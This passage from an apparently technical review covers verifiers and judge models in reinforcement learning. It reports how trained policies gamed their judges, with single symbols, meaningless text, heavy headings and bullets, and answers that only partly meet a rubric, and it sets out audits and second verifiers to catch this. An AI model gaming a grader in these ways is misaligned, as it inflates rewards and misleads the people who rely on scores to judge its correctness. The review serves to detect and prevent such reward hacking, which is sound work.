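| Other subjects | 4B | 46.5 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| Other subjects | 8B | 49.5 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| MATH | 4B | 40.5 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 |
| MATH | 8B | 44.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 51.4 |

CER beat exact match by 2.2 to 7.1 points. Math-Verify achieved most of that gain too, scoring slightly higher than CER on MATH and within 1.1 points of it on the other subjects. The tests used multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, so they do not show whether CER produces better free-form answers, which is the purpose of using it.

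CER reuses the reasoning that the policy has already written for training, but it has to compute many extra probabilities, up to 272 per question with 16 rollouts and M = 16. One run took 67 hours with CER, 57.5 with *General-Reasoner*'s verifier and 45 with exact match. With M = 4, CER took 56 hours and scored 48.0%, so it kept most of the benefit in less time.

CER also depends on the probability the policy already assigns to the reference. If none of the reasoning leads the policy to give the reference a noticeable probability, every answer gets a reward close to zero, much as under exact match.

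### How policies exploit judge models

The failed runs in *From Accuracy to Robustness* used a judge fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. Fine-tuning raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the rule had rejected. But after about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the reward from this judge rose sharply while GPT-4o's score for the same policy fell. The policy had learned to output a lone symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted as a correct answer.

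The researchers then tried 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on a range of judges. Some kinds fooled the fine-tuned judge about a third of the time. The small Qwen model from *QwenLong-L1* did better but still accepted up to 12.5% of answers of the six kinds the paper reports in detail. Larger models were usually harder to fool, though those specialised in mathematics remained vulnerable.

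xVerify-3B, a model trained to give a verdict without writing any reasoning first, accepted at most about 1% of those six kinds. When the researchers trained with it, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. A related xVerify model rejected nearly half of the right mathematics answers in *VerifyBench*, so resistance to manipulation may come with more false negatives. Checking answers with a rule first would recover some of them.

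A weakness in a judge harms training only if the policy exploits it. The untrained judge and *General-Reasoner*'s verifier also failed many of these tests, yet no policy exploited them during training. The researchers suspect that their policies were not capable enough to do so. If so, the same judges would be riskier with a stronger model.

Large judges have weaknesses too. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in one of 16 training runs, where a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HotpotQA with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

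On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference or its main words. On HotpotQA the two figures were 50.7% and 16.0%. The post does not explain why the SimpleQA acceptance rate is so far below the peak in the training curve. The model had begun to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of supposed background.

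Grading the same answers again did not expose the problem. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34% over five repeats, so the judge was making the same mistakes each time.

Su then tested whether the layout was responsible. GPT-4o rewrote several models' answers with headings and bullet points, with instructions not to change the content, and then graded them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The exploiting model's score rose from 31.3% to 41.3% on SimpleQA and fell from 50.7% to 46.7% on HotpotQA. When a different model did the rewriting, the exploiting model's score fell slightly on both benchmarks.

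The test suggests that layout alone can make the judge favor an answer. But a capable model might also have corrected some answers while rewriting them, and Su does not report how many rewritten answers contained the reference.

Su replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt that asks for one word, and has not seen the behaviour since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because the behaviour had appeared in only one of 16 runs. If the chance per run were still one in 16, 20 later runs would have about a 27% chance of not showing it.

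Similar problems arise when a judge scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions and had three judges from different model families check the results. With a weak training judge, the reward rose a lot with no corresponding improvement in the other judges' scores. The weak judge often gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, or for a point that the answer only implied.

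Stronger judges made fewer of these mistakes but could not repair the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A criterion that checks only whether an answer mentions something has the same flaw as a substring rule, even when the judge applies it perfectly.

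### An order of checks

The first check is to read some answers before training starts. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) ruled out two verifiers by examining a small set of problems by hand. It then ran the remaining verifiers on a larger set of rollouts and compared the results with human judgements.

Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately helps because each group reveals a different error. Suppose a rule accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and a reader finds that 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong and 20 of 100 rejected ones are right. Scaled up, that makes 20 wrong answers accepted and 120 right answers rejected. The full set then has 500 right and 500 wrong answers, so the rule accepts 4% of the wrong ones and rejects 24% of the right ones.

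Answers that were the only ones in their group to earn the reward deserve particular attention because they affect the weights most. The audit also needs repeating during training, with new answers from the current policy.

Between audits, a program can record the average length of the answer field and the share of rollouts that contain an answer. If answers grow longer, someone needs to read a sample of them. A falling answer rate is a warning sign of collapse. Penalties for leaving out the answer have sometimes prevented this. With a judge model, the program should also count headings and bullet points. In Su's exploiting run, 59% of the HotpotQA answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

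A second verifier can then check whether the reward still tracks correctness as well as it did at the start. *From Accuracy to Robustness* had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and compared its scores with the training reward. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, grading 1,000 answers every 50 steps would take about 208,000 calls, or 4% of the number needed to judge every rollout.

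The final evaluation should also use a verifier that wasn't used in training. Su's model seemed to improve on questions it had never seen because GPT-4o graded both the training and the test answers. The second verifier doesn't have to be better than the first, but it should fail in different ways. A substring match was enough to expose the problem with GPT-4o, and a judge model can expose similar problems in a policy trained on substring match. Reviewers should start with the answers on which the two verifiers disagree.
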